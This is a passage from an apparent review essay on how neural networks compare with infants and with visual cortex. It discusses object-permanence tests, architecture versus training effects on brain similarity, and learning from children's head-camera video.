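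The 93.3% figure is hard to explain from the individual scores. If the four networks made independent errors, at least one would be right on about 98% of pairs, and the most confident network would have to be right on nearly all of those pairs to reach that figure.

These networks have no memory of earlier frames, so they can't expect a hidden object to return. Internò and colleagues don't claim that the networks represent physics. They also compared one network with EEG recordings from adults who watched objects appear or vanish behind a screen. Both the network's measure and the EEG responded after an impossible event. While the objects were hidden, an EEG signal linked to the number of objects a person is tracking stayed high, but the network's measure fell towards zero. A network can therefore do well on IntPhys 2 without object permanence, so testers should also look for a trace of the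 object while it is hidden.

The general-purpose models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well models released in 2026 would do.

### Training on what children see

Babies might do better than networks trained on online tutorials because they see different things. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* by training V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, a pixel predictor trained on the children's video scored 53%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%.

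Su and colleagues conclude that more video, or more realistic video, may not be enough, and suggest that children also learn from their own actions. That could be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Every network scored close to 50%, so the benchmark was too hard to show whether one kind of training video was better than another. The children were also 6 to 32 months old when they wore the cameras, whereas babies show signs of object permanence at two and a half months.

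A further problem is that the networks had different amounts of training. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, estimate from the released network's records that it had processed only about 260 hours of video, counting repeats. Garrido and colleagues' networks had processed about a thousand times as much. A fair comparison would give networks the same amount of training on either kind of video and test them on both IntPhys and IntPhys 2.

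Xu and Cai trained their own V-JEPA on recordings from a larger collection of 868 hours, made with cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. Its accuracy ended near 50% on PLATO's test videos and in the mid-50s on IntPhys when they measured error only around the impossible event. With repeats, the model processed about 1,500 hours of video, still far less than the original V-JEPA did, so it remains unknown whether a child's view of the world is enough.

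### Finding where the error occurs

Xu and Cai mainly asked whether a network's error rises at the place and time of the impossible event. They marked the parts of each frame where the object differed between the two videos and compared the error there with the error over the whole frame. They based the idea partly on infant studies in which babies' gaze location or pupil changes revealed reactions that total looking time did not.

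At an early stage of the network's training on children's video, the two measures resulted in different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). In one pair, the impossible video's error was 0.069 higher around the event but 0.017 lower over the whole picture. In another, the overall verdict was right only because of errors elsewhere in the picture. For the network that Su and colleagues had trained, accuracy on continuity was about 80% when measured over the whole picture but 54% around the event, so much of its apparent success came from errors away from the event.

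Measuring error locally can still give the wrong verdict. If a ball moves through the marked area in the possible video and is missing in the impossible one, its movement can make the possible video harder to predict. Xu and Cai suggest that this explains some of the pairs for which local error gave the wrong verdict.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested the effect of movement directly. They made videos of a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Normally the ball would stop at the platform and fall through the gap, and the other two outcomes are impossible. In both scenes, V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped. Its error was therefore correctly higher for the impossible outcome at the gap, but wrongly higher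 for the normal outcome at the platform. An average over both scenes would have hidden this difference.

The researchers then classified a video as impossible if its error exceeded a single threshold. This wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos. In other tests, a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 often had higher errors when the researchers replaced a video with one frozen frame, and lower errors when they changed the colours throughout.

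These experiments concern solid objects and support rather than hidden objects, but the same doubts apply to any test based on prediction error. For example, *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a network without built-in objects has higher prediction error when an object teleports, but Hristov and colleagues found that a change of colour alone also raises the error of such networks. A convincing test of object permanence should show the same movement in scenes where it is possible and impossible, and include colour changes that don't affect the physics.

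### Whether objects have to be built in

A network doesn't need built-in object representations to pass the simpler tests. V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys is strong evidence for this, especially since untrained networks scored near chance. The networks without object representations that were compared with PLATO failed, but they were small and trained on far less video than V-JEPA. Built-in object representations probably reduce the amount of training a network needs, but it's unclear by how much, because PLATO received perfect outlines of the objects and trained on scenes similar to those in its tests.

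The chicks set a higher standard, because thousands of impossible events didn't change where they searched. None of these studies gave a network the same experience. V-JEPA would probably learn from it that objects switch screens, because training by prediction adjusts a network to whatever usually happens. ADEPT probably wouldn't, because its physics engine doesn't change with experience.

Researchers could test this by training networks on films of the chicks' impossible world, then comparing their predictions for the two screens after the object disappears. If V-JEPA learns to expect the switch, one possible remedy is to build in objects. Another is to train the network first on smooth, visible motion and then freeze some of its layers, which would imitate the critical period that Wood and colleagues propose. If that were enough to preserve the expectation that hidden objects persist,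 the network would need early learning that later experience can't undo, but not built-in objects.

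## Changing the architecture

ADEPT and V-JEPA differ in architecture, training and task, so comparing them can't show what built-in objects contribute. To isolate the effect of architecture, a researcher has to train two designs on the same images with the same objective and training recipe, start each from several sets of random weights, and score them the same way.

The training recipe is the hardest part of an architecture comparison to keep fair, because settings that work well for a convolutional network may work badly for a transformer. ResNet-50's accuracy on shuffled photographs depended heavily on its recipe. It's best to tune each design with equal effort, then check whether the result holds under other recipes.

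The researcher should also score each design before training. The table gives invented similarity scores for two designs.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Design B | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Design A's concepts start out closer to human ones, but the advantage disappears with training. How much architecture appears to matter therefore depends on whether the networks are tested before or after training.

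Further controls can show what kind of training matters. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* used five versions of one eight-layer convolutional network. One was trained to recognise objects, one to recognise scenes, one on object photographs with randomly assigned labels, and one on structured noise. The fifth was left untrained. If random labels raised the score as much as correct ones, the gain wouldn't depend on learning about objects.

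The term "untrained" needs a definition because many networks rescale each unit's activity using averages collected during training. An untrained network has no such averages unless the researcher runs some images through it. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared two untrained networks that differed in this respect. For one person's brain data, their RSA scores differed by 0.047, but their encoding-model scores differed by only 0.002.

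### Untrained networks as models of cortex

In November 2025, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner published a comparison of dozens of wide, untrained networks with brain recordings from monkeys and people. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that some of the convolutional networks matched the recordings almost as well as classic trained networks. In these networks, later layers have fewer positions but many more filters. For example, a layer might turn a 64 by 64 grid with 100 filters into an 8 by 8 grid with 10,000 filters. The network then keeps less information about where things are and responds to many more combinations of features. Widening transformers and fully connected networks in the same way helped much less.

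The researchers tested two later stages of ventral visual cortex in macaques, V4 and inferior temporal cortex, and early, middle and high-level regions in people. They used encoding models for all the networks, so the freedom to fit weights can't by itself explain why convolutional networks gained more than the others. This is good evidence that convolution produces useful features even with random filters. Wang and Ponce (2025) conclude in their commentary, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, that structure alone can help explain the resemblance.

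The result is much weaker evidence about concepts. The untrained network was far worse at classifying scenes than a trained AlexNet, so it could predict brain activity without separating the categories that people use.

Results from RSA are generally less favourable to untrained networks. But Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, reported that in two versions of AlexNet, architecture contributed more than learned weights to similarity with inferior temporal cortex. Storrs and colleagues later compared nine architectures with fMRI data from 24 people who saw 62 pictures. In inferior temporal cortex, trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, so the untrained networks reached about 64% of the trained level (1 / 1.57).

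Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared brain regions using a small network with three convolutional layers. The table gives the network's average RSA scores with brain data from three people. LOC is the lateral occipital complex, a later visual region that responds to objects.

| | Untrained | Trained on labels | Lower bound of noise ceiling |
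|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| LOC | −0.003 | 0.008 | 0.018 |

The V1 result didn't hold up, which weakens the apparent pattern that architecture explains early vision and training explains later vision. The network had trained on images 32 pixels wide but was tested on images 224 pixels wide. When the test images were also 32 pixels wide, the trained and untrained networks did equally well at V1. Matching the noise ceiling there also required very little, since a single number giving each picture's brightness scored 0.054.

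### How a choice of normalisation reversed the result

In the later study, Leutenegger traced the untrained network's advantage to a pattern of activity that all the pictures had in common. An invented example shows how such a pattern can distort RSA. Suppose one picture adds 1, −2 and 1 to the activity of three voxels, and another adds −1, 2 and −1. These patterns are opposites, so their dissimilarity is 2. If every picture also adds 10, 0 and −10, the totals are 11, −2 and −9 for the first picture and 9, 2 and −11 for the second, and their dissimilarity falls to 0.06. Subtracting each voxel's average across pictures removes the common pattern and restores the dissimilarity of 2.

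If the common pattern stays in the data, the dissimilarity between two pictures depends mostly on how strongly each one activates the region. In V1, that strength follows the picture's contrast. The untrained network's dissimilarity matrix also depended mostly on response strength, more so than the trained network's did, and this helped the untrained network match V1.

When Leutenegger standardised each unit in the networks, the untrained network went from leading by 0.030 to trailing by 0.011. Across 28 versions of the analysis, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, clearly behind in 9 and not clearly different in 14. With the Natural Scenes Dataset and its standard normalisation, none of the 28 favoured the untrained network. When Leutenegger left the common pattern in those data, the untrained network led by 0.116, but the lead disappeared once he removed the effect of response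 strength from both matrices.

The trained network came out ahead in both datasets when the comparison used encoding models. But a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast did better than every network, so none of them was a good model of V1.

Training may still do little to improve predictions of V1. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) compared networks with the same architecture and training images. Supervised training was only modestly better than random weights, and handmade filters for edges of different angles and widths predicted V1 much better than the trained networks did.

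The trained network's lead at LOC is more consistent. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) found this lead at every image size, with a difference of 0.012 at 32 pixels and 0.011 at 224. In the November study, the trained network also scored higher at LOC in all 36 combinations of settings, but the interval excluded zero in only 20. The lead is small, and none of six larger networks showed a clear lead in all four main analyses.

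### Measure, width and region

Much of the conflict between Kazemian and colleagues' result and the RSA results probably comes from the use of different measures. An encoding model can give more weight to the useful features among thousands of random ones, whereas plain RSA weights them all equally. In Storrs and colleagues' data, fitting the features to the brain improved the match by 124%, more than twice the gain from training.

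But fitting doesn't always favour untrained networks, as Leutenegger's V1 results show. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports random-weight convolutional networks that beat trained classifiers under RSA as well as regression. However, an evolutionary search had selected their architectures for high brain scores, so brain data shaped these networks but not the classifiers.

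Width probably matters most when a regression is fitted to the network's features, because each additional random filter gives the regression another feature to use. Width has less effect on plain RSA, where the distance between two pictures combines the differences across all filters. Once there are many random filters, adding more barely changes the pattern of distances. Leutenegger's first layer had only 32 filters, so its scores are weak evidence of how a very wide network would do under an encoding model.

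The brain region can't explain the whole conflict, since Kazemian and colleagues also tested high-level cortex, but it does affect how much training can add. Brightness, contrast and edges explain much of the activity in V1, but later regions also distinguish categories, which random filters capture poorly. Even a little learning may help with this. Passi (2025) found that brief training without labels greatly improved a network's predictions of fMRI data.

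Differences in measure and width therefore most likely explain most of the conflict in higher regions, and the difference in region most likely explains why training matters less in V1. A direct test would be to build one convolutional design in narrow and wide versions, train some copies of each and leave others untrained, and score them all with both measures in early and late regions.

### A comparison of 224 networks

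Researchers compare trained networks to test whether architecture still matters after learning. In the largest such study, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 networks with human brain responses, using more than 1.8 billion regressions and 50,300 representational similarity analyses.

Conwell and colleagues compared networks that differed in one factor, keeping the others as constant as possible. Comparing the average transformer with the average convolutional network would mix the effects of architecture and data if the transformers had trained on more images.

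Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses about equally well. Networks trained only on images also did about as well as networks trained to match images with language. Differences in training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

A tie between two architectures could mean that they learned equally brain-like features or that the measure can't detect the difference. Conwell and colleagues found that many networks had similar scores despite clear differences in their representations, which suggested to them that the standard methods may be too flexible to detect such differences. Avitan and Golan's simulations support this concern, because the best-fitting network often had a different type of architecture from the one that generated the data. The 224-network comparison is therefore strong evidence that architecture makes little difference to these scores,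 but only moderate evidence that it makes little difference to what networks learn.

Newer designs aren't reliably better either. Diaz (2025) used representational similarity analysis (RSA), without fitting, to compare networks with brain responses to 72 inanimate objects. AlexNet, from 2012, matched or beat networks that are top performers on the Brain-Score benchmark. Size is also part of an architecture, and Raugel and colleagues found that larger networks had higher brain scores within one family of transformers.

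### A test on which architecture matters more

In *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about architecture. They tested 32 networks for 15 known properties of human and monkey vision, using pictures made to reveal each property instead of predicting responses to photographs. For example, people find left-right mirror images such as "b" and "d" more alike than upside-down ones such as "b" and "p". Each test gives a score between −1 and 1, and a negative score means the network has the opposite tendency.

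All 14 architectures trained on ImageNet showed the mirror effect, but other properties depended on the design. Many convolutional networks followed Weber's law, but none of the ImageNet-trained transformers did. Under this law, how noticeable a change is depends on its relative size, so lengthening a line from 10 to 11 centimetres is about as noticeable as lengthening one from 20 to 22. People are more sensitive to overall shape than to local shape, and only standard vision transformers came close to matching this. When Rajesh and colleagues mapped the networks by their results on all the tests, the networks clustered mainly by architecture.

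This result is a counterexample to the idea that architecture hardly matters, because tests with controlled pictures can detect differences that scores on ordinary photographs miss. The evidence that architecture matters more than training is weaker. The comparison covered 14 architectures but only three kinds of training images, so architecture had more opportunity to produce variation. Some differences that seemed to come from architecture also changed with training. For example, transformers followed Weber's law after training on scenes or faces, so their architecture doesn't prevent it.

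No design was human-like on every test. The models with the highest overall scores included both convolutional networks and transformers, and they differed in their training images and objectives.

### Dimensions that different designs share

Different architectures might get similar brain scores because they learn some of the same things. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) tested this by splitting each layer's activity into principal components, which are independent directions along which activity varies across pictures. Chen and Bonner measured how well other networks could predict each component. A component's universality is the median of these correlations, so if three other networks predict it with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, its universality is 0.8. They calculated its brain similarity by predicting it from the fMRI responses of each of eight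 people and averaging the correlations.

One study examined networks that included 19 architectures trained to classify ImageNet photographs and nine copies of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks. Most dimensions of the networks' representations were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. The dimensions that networks shared were the most brain-like. The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how similar it was to the brain was 0.65 across architectures and 0.68 across tasks.

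Part of this relationship arises because components that account for more variance are easier to predict from anything. When Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank by variance, the correlations fell to 0.40 and 0.32, which is still evidence of a real relationship. They also found almost no dimensions that were strongly brain-like but present in only a few designs. One would expect to find such dimensions if a particular architecture were the key to resembling the brain.

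Reducing each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions hardly changed its RSA score, raising it slightly on average. So RSA mostly measures features that trained networks share, and is poorly suited to finding what a particular architecture adds. Any features that only one architecture learns may still affect how it classifies new cases.

Universality alone doesn't make a dimension brain-like. Untrained networks also shared dimensions with each other, but those were much less similar to the brain. In a late layer, they represented features such as broad changes in brightness, and their similarity structure correlated at only 0.05 with that of the pictures' captions, compared with 0.37 for the shared dimensions of trained networks.

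In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 162 networks and human judgments. They used 22,248 pictures of the 1,854 THINGS concepts and described each network's similarity structure with 50 dimensions. They then matched the dimensions between networks to see which recurred.

The shared dimensions mostly grouped pictures by what they showed, such as animals or food. People who labelled a sample of the dimensions called 80% of the most universal ones semantic, or both semantic and visual, and found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal ones. Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better (r = 0.76). Within each network, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. These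 results connect universality to concepts more directly than the fMRI results do, although 42% is still low.

Mahner and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture on universality among 64 networks trained on the same ImageNet classification task, but a moderate effect remains possible. The p-value was 0.33 after correction for five comparisons, which implies about 0.07 before correction, and the interval for the share of variance due to architecture ran up to 29%.

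To test what architecture provides without training, Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis in the same study with untrained versions of 79 architectures. The dimensions these networks shared predicted 35.2% of human choices, compared with 43.8% for trained networks. Guessing would predict 33.3%, so the untrained networks beat it by 1.9 percentage points and the trained networks by 10.5. Training therefore matters far more for human similarity judgments than one would expect from the untrained networks' brain scores.

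### Initial weights as a source of bias

Most of these comparisons start training from random weights, which can make an architecture seem to lack a bias it could have with other starting weights. Bencomo and colleagues tested this with 430 networks of four types: multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs (which read their input piece by piece and carry a memory forward).

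They used meta-learning, which adjusts a network's initial weights so that it learns new tasks quickly. The program gives the network a small task, such as learning which objects are daxes from a few examples, and takes one training step:

θ′ = θ − α × (gradient of the error on the examples)

Here θ is the set of initial weights, θ′ is the set of weights after the step, and α is a learned step size for each weight. The program then measures the error of θ′ on other cases from the same task and changes θ and α to reduce that error. After thousands of tasks, the initial weights contain assumptions that suit tasks of that kind, while the architecture stays the same.

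In the world of sixteen objects, networks that saw the objects as images and trained from random weights for 200 steps on five examples reached 63.5% to 71.7% accuracy, depending on the architecture. After meta-learning, they reached 82.3% to 85.8% in one step. The gap between the best and worst architectures fell from 8.2 to 3.5 percentage points. With ten examples, it fell from 6.7 to 1.1 points.

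A harder task was to learn 20 handwritten characters from five examples of each. The test characters came from alphabets outside the training set. The table gives accuracy after 200 training steps from random weights, and after one step from initial weights learned on all 30 training alphabets or only on the ancient ones. Random guessing would give 5% accuracy.

| | Random | Learned, all alphabets | Learned, ancient alphabets |
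|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

When both started from random weights, the convolutional network beat the transformer by 62 percentage points. Learned initial weights cut that lead to 5 points, or to 34 if they were learned only from ancient alphabets. Learned weights can therefore replace much of what convolution provides, as long as the earlier tasks are varied enough. The LSTM still scored low, so learned weights can't make every architecture suitable for every task.

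No architecture performed well on tasks very different from those used in meta-learning. In another experiment, networks learned functions that give the remainder after division by a fixed number. After meta-learning with divisors from 1 to 20, their average squared error was below 0.3 on those divisors but above 50 on divisors from 21 to 40.

### Reading a bias off a design

Architecture alone isn't enough to predict how a network will generalise, because a transformer can acquire preferences like those of a convolutional network from its initial weights or training images. If a transformer fails a test that people pass, researchers should therefore try other initial weights and training images before blaming the architecture. A convolutional network's success doesn't show that its architecture was necessary either, because another design might have learned the same thing.

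This also limits what networks with random weights can reveal about innate human biases, since evolution could have shaped the brain's initial connection strengths as well as its overall wiring.

A convincing claim about an architecture should hold across several training sets and with both random and learned initial weights. It should also be tested on examples unlike the training examples, because Bencomo and colleagues' architectures differed most on these after meta-learning. The convolutional network's advantage with handwritten characters meets much of this standard. It appeared with both kinds of initial weights and, among networks with learned weights, was largest when their earlier training was narrow.

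## Changing the training images

Training images can matter more than architecture. In the comparison of 224 networks, they had the largest and most consistent effect. But "more data" can mean more images, different content, a different order or a different viewpoint, and two image collections usually differ in several of these ways at once.

To separate them, a researcher should keep the architecture, objective and number of training steps the same and change one property of the images:

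- Number: train on a random 1%, 10% and 100% of one collection.
- Content: train on equal numbers of images from different collections.
- Order: train on the same images sorted and shuffled.
- Viewpoint: train on recordings of the same scene from two positions, such as a child's and a parent's.

A study should also report how many times the network saw each image. Ten million images shown 100 times each and a billion images shown once each both add up to a billion presentations, but the second set is far more varied.

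### Everyday, satellite and cell images

Raugel and colleagues varied network size, length of training and type of image within DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learn without labels. They trained five sizes, from 21 million to 7 billion weights, on 1.7 billion everyday images from Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. They also trained three copies of the 300-million-weight version on 10 million images each, using everyday images for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third.

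The researchers used encoding models to compare the networks with fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset. For the largest network, the average correlation across voxels was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after.

Size mattered much less. From smallest to largest, the four smaller networks scored 0.096, 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107, so having about 50 times as many weights added only 0.011. The gain was larger in prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, than in early visual areas. The largest network scored 0.09, below all four. Either the benefit of size reverses at some point or the two analyses averaged the voxels differently, so it's safer to compare scores only within each analysis.

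All three types of image raised the scores, but everyday images raised them most. This advantage appeared in most brain regions, including V1. The network trained on everyday images also did best on two other measures. One tests whether its early and late layers match early and late brain regions, and the other tests whether those layers match early and late moments of the brain's response.

This is strong evidence that the content of the images matters, because the three networks had the same architecture, number of training images and length of training. Each trained for 5 million steps of 2,048 images, which is about 10 billion presentations, or about 1,000 per image.

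The experiment doesn't show which part of the content matters. Satellite and cell images differ from everyday photographs in colour, viewpoint, scale and the presence of objects. Raugel and colleagues suggest that everyday images work best because human brains have had similar experience. But the people in the scanner were looking at everyday photographs, so the networks trained on satellite and cell images had to process an unfamiliar kind of picture. Recording people's responses to satellite images would help separate the two explanations. If the network trained on everyday images still matched people best, similarity between the training and test pictures couldn't be the reason.

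### Which brain regions a network matches first

Raugel and colleagues also measured how soon in training the largest network reached half its final score for each brain region. Averaged over the brain, this took about 2% of the training, or 800 million presentations. The network reached that point first for early visual areas and last for prefrontal areas. The time it took correlated at 0.91 with a region's distance from V1.

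The regions that the network matched late also expand the most between infancy and adulthood (r = 0.88). They tend to have a thicker cortex, slower activity and less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals. Raugel and colleagues suggest that training may partly follow the same course as brain development.

However, the analysis covered only 15 regions, and these properties tend to change together from the back of the brain to the front, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence. Networks also generally learn simple features before complex ones, which could produce the same order without any closer resemblance to development. The brain data came only from adults, so testing the idea would require scans of children at several ages.

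### Video from three children

To find out what a network can learn from a child's surroundings, researchers need recordings from the child's point of view. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings from three children, S, A and Y, who wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The recordings cover homes, cars, gardens and walks. They aren't a random sample of childhood, because all three mothers were psychologists, none of the children had siblings during the recording period, and most of Y's recordings were made between 7 and 10 in the morning.

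Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on this video without labels. They took five frames a second, 9 million in all, and trained some networks on recordings from one child and others on recordings from all three. They then froze the networks and tested them on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places, mostly by training a single-layer readout. The table gives average performance as a percentage of what the same network achieved when trained on all of ImageNet.

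| Training images | Relative performance |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet (1.28 million photographs) | 100% |
| Short, varied online clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A random 10% of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| None (untrained) | 18.6% |

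The standard errors for the partly trained networks are about 6 to 8 points, so the small differences mean little. But the table suggests that variety matters more than hours of video. Adding 278 hours from two other children to S's recordings raised the score by only half a point, while using ten times as many ImageNet photographs raised it by 30. A child's viewpoint gave little or no advantage over an adult's on these tasks.

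The network trained on S's video also grouped pictures of dogs, birds, vehicles and food without being trained on labels, but it was more sensitive to backgrounds than the ImageNet network. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may need training images that show objects against many different backgrounds to learn to separate objects from backgrounds. Video from a child who always sees the same high chair in the same kitchen has little of this variety.

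These tests measure how useful the network's features are, not how closely they resemble a child's.

### Learning what words refer to

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) added transcribed speech in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They used 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances from 61 hours of S's recordings. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words spoken at that moment. Training made the lists more alike for matching frames and utterances and less alike for mismatched ones.

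In each test trial, the researchers gave the model a word such as "ball" and four frames from S's video. The model chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the utterances so that words no longer matched what S was seeing, accuracy fell to 26.7%. With random visual features, accuracy was 38.0%. The model's accuracy therefore depended on both the timing of the speech and useful visual features.

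CLIP, which learned from far more data, scored only 66.7% on the same test. Some of the frames were ambiguous, so the similar scores don't show that the child's video taught the model nearly as much as CLIP had learned. On 64 kinds of object photographed against a white background, CLIP scored 99.4% and the model trained on S's video only 34.7%. The second test is more relevant to concepts because it requires the model to apply a word to objects it has never seen.

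The model's mistakes also show how a child's surroundings can shape a concept. People mostly said "hand" when S was playing with sand, so the model associated "hand" with sand. A child could avoid this mistake by knowing what the speaker was pointing at, or by assuming that "sand" and "hand" have different meanings.

*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the work with all three children, using automatic transcripts. On 41 categories, again with four choices, the best models scored 51% for S, 43% for A and 49% for Y. Vong and Lake suspect that A's model did worse because her parents often talked about things that weren't in view. In a separate test, training on 3.5 times as much video of S as in the original study raised accuracy only to 63.2%. The result therefore holds for more than one child, but adding more video of the same child improves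 accuracy only slightly.

### A larger set of recordings

BabyView is a newer collection with sharper video from more children. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) described 493 hours, and BabyView's *Dataset* page lists a later release of 1,428 hours. The 2024 paper reported that models performed better when trained on more video, but still worse than models trained on curated collections, especially in vision.

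In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on 863 hours of BabyView and on other collections of roughly the same size. Their test covers nouns, adjectives and grammar, and random guessing scores 50%. The table shows the results for a model that matches images with text, as CLIP does.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% |
| The same, with 75% of captions shuffled | 61.2% |
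| Instructional videos | 56.1% |
| BabyView | 53.6% |
| Adults' head cameras | 50.8% |
| Captioned photographs, all captions shuffled | 48.8% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that speech often doesn't match what the child is seeing. People often talk to a child about something that happened earlier or is in another room. Shuffling the captions of photographs to create such mismatches did reduce accuracy. But training on the photographs with three-quarters of their captions shuffled still produced 61.2% accuracy, well above the score for BabyView. So either the speech in BabyView matches the view even less often than the shuffled captions match the photographs, or something else about the video makes learning harder.

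The quality of the visual features is probably part of the answer. Before any training with speech, the network trained on BabyView's images scored 50.9 on a group of object-recognition tests, while the network trained on the photographs scored 66.4. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, 2026) also found that models linked words to objects far better when their visual features came from internet images than when they came only from children's video. The models' progress over training also differed substantially from children's. To find out why a model fails to learn words from a child's recordings, researchers should vary the visual training and the speech separately.

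These near-chance results are consistent with Vong and colleagues' 61.6%. Vong and colleagues tested their model on frames from the same child's surroundings, showing things people often talked about. Lin and colleagues tested rare as well as common words, with both realistic and cartoon pictures. The earlier model's 34.7% on white backgrounds had already suggested that it would struggle with unfamiliar pictures.

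### One child, in order

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with BabyView on different tasks. The network sees one video frame and a tenth of the patches of a slightly later frame, and learns to fill in the rest of the later frame. It can then estimate motion and depth, find the outlines of objects and predict what happens when a hand pushes something. After training on 868 hours of BabyView, it judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy.

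A version trained on only 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks. So did versions that went through that child's video once, in order of age, with frames shuffled only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. These abilities therefore don't seem to require video from more children or repeated passes in random order.

This result doesn't contradict the finding that images that sharpen with age, imitating changes in eyesight from birth, increase shape bias only if they come in the right order. The recordings in this experiment began at nine months and came from an ordinary camera, and the models were tested on different tasks. The experiment therefore can't show whether early blurred vision matters.

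Aw and colleagues also measured how much brain similarity a network loses when BabyView replaces its usual training video. In later visual areas, encoding scores fell by 10.4% for V-JEPA 2 and by about 2% for their own network. This suggests that some networks lose less than others when trained on a child's video, but the switch also reduced V-JEPA 2's training data far more. V-JEPA 2 usually trains on more than a million hours of video, whereas the largest set Aw and colleagues used for their own network had about 7,000.

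### How much a child sees

A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for 8,760 hours (2 × 365 × 12), or about 31.5 million seconds, by her second birthday. The comparison with ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs depends on what counts as one image.

| One image for every | Images by age two | Compared with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth of a second | 158 million | 123 times as many |
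| Second | 31.5 million | 25 times as many |
| Minute | 0.5 million | 0.4 times as many |

Counting five images a second matches Orhan and Lake's procedure but exaggerates the variety, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Counting one a minute leaves out much of what the child sees. Assuming ten waking hours a day, as Aw and colleagues do, would reduce every count by a sixth.

Orhan and Lake's results offer another way to compare the two. S's 194 hours of video contain about 3.5 million frames at five frames per second and were as useful as 128,000 ImageNet photographs, or about 27 frames per photograph. At that rate, two years of waking life would be equivalent to 5.8 million photographs, about 4.5 times as many as ImageNet contains. This is probably an overestimate, because each extra hour from the same home adds less.

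The recordings cover only a small part of a childhood. Vong and colleagues estimate that their 61 hours are about 1% of S's waking time between 6 and 25 months. Sullivan and colleagues describe the full SAYCam collection as about 100 times smaller than a child's experience, as do Orhan and Lake. That ratio seems too high for a toddler. A child has about 10,950 waking hours by age two and a half, which is 23 times the 472 hours from all three children and 56 times the 194 hours from S.

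Children clearly need much less visual experience than the largest networks. DINOv3 may match brain regions in the order in which they mature, but it took 800 million image presentations to reach half its final brain score. A person seeing five images a second for 12 hours a day would take about ten years to see that many. The full training, at 10 million steps of 4,096 images, would take about 520 years.

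### What is still built in

Orhan and Lake conclude that networks can learn useful visual features from a child's experience "without strong inductive biases". They mean biases about particular subjects, such as an innate ability to separate objects or a tendency to group things by kind. The networks still have other built-in biases, and the paper lists several.

The architecture builds complex features from simpler ones and treats a pattern similarly wherever it appears. Augmentation adds further assumptions, for example that colour and exact position matter little. Children don't receive altered copies of what they see, although Orhan and Lake point out that the eye's sharp central vision may have an effect similar to cropping.

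The readout can contribute too. Most of Orhan and Lake's scores depend on labelled examples that the child never had. Aw and colleagues avoid labels by giving their network fixed procedures. For instance, to find an object, a program shifts one patch of the picture and checks which other parts the network predicts will move with it. This builds in the assumption that parts of an object move together. The same network did worse on every task with a simpler readout that compared features. Aw and colleagues accept that their model has innate structure, including these procedures, and argue only that it learns its content from experience.

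Models that learn words get help from transcripts, which divide speech into separate words. A baby has to find the word boundaries herself.

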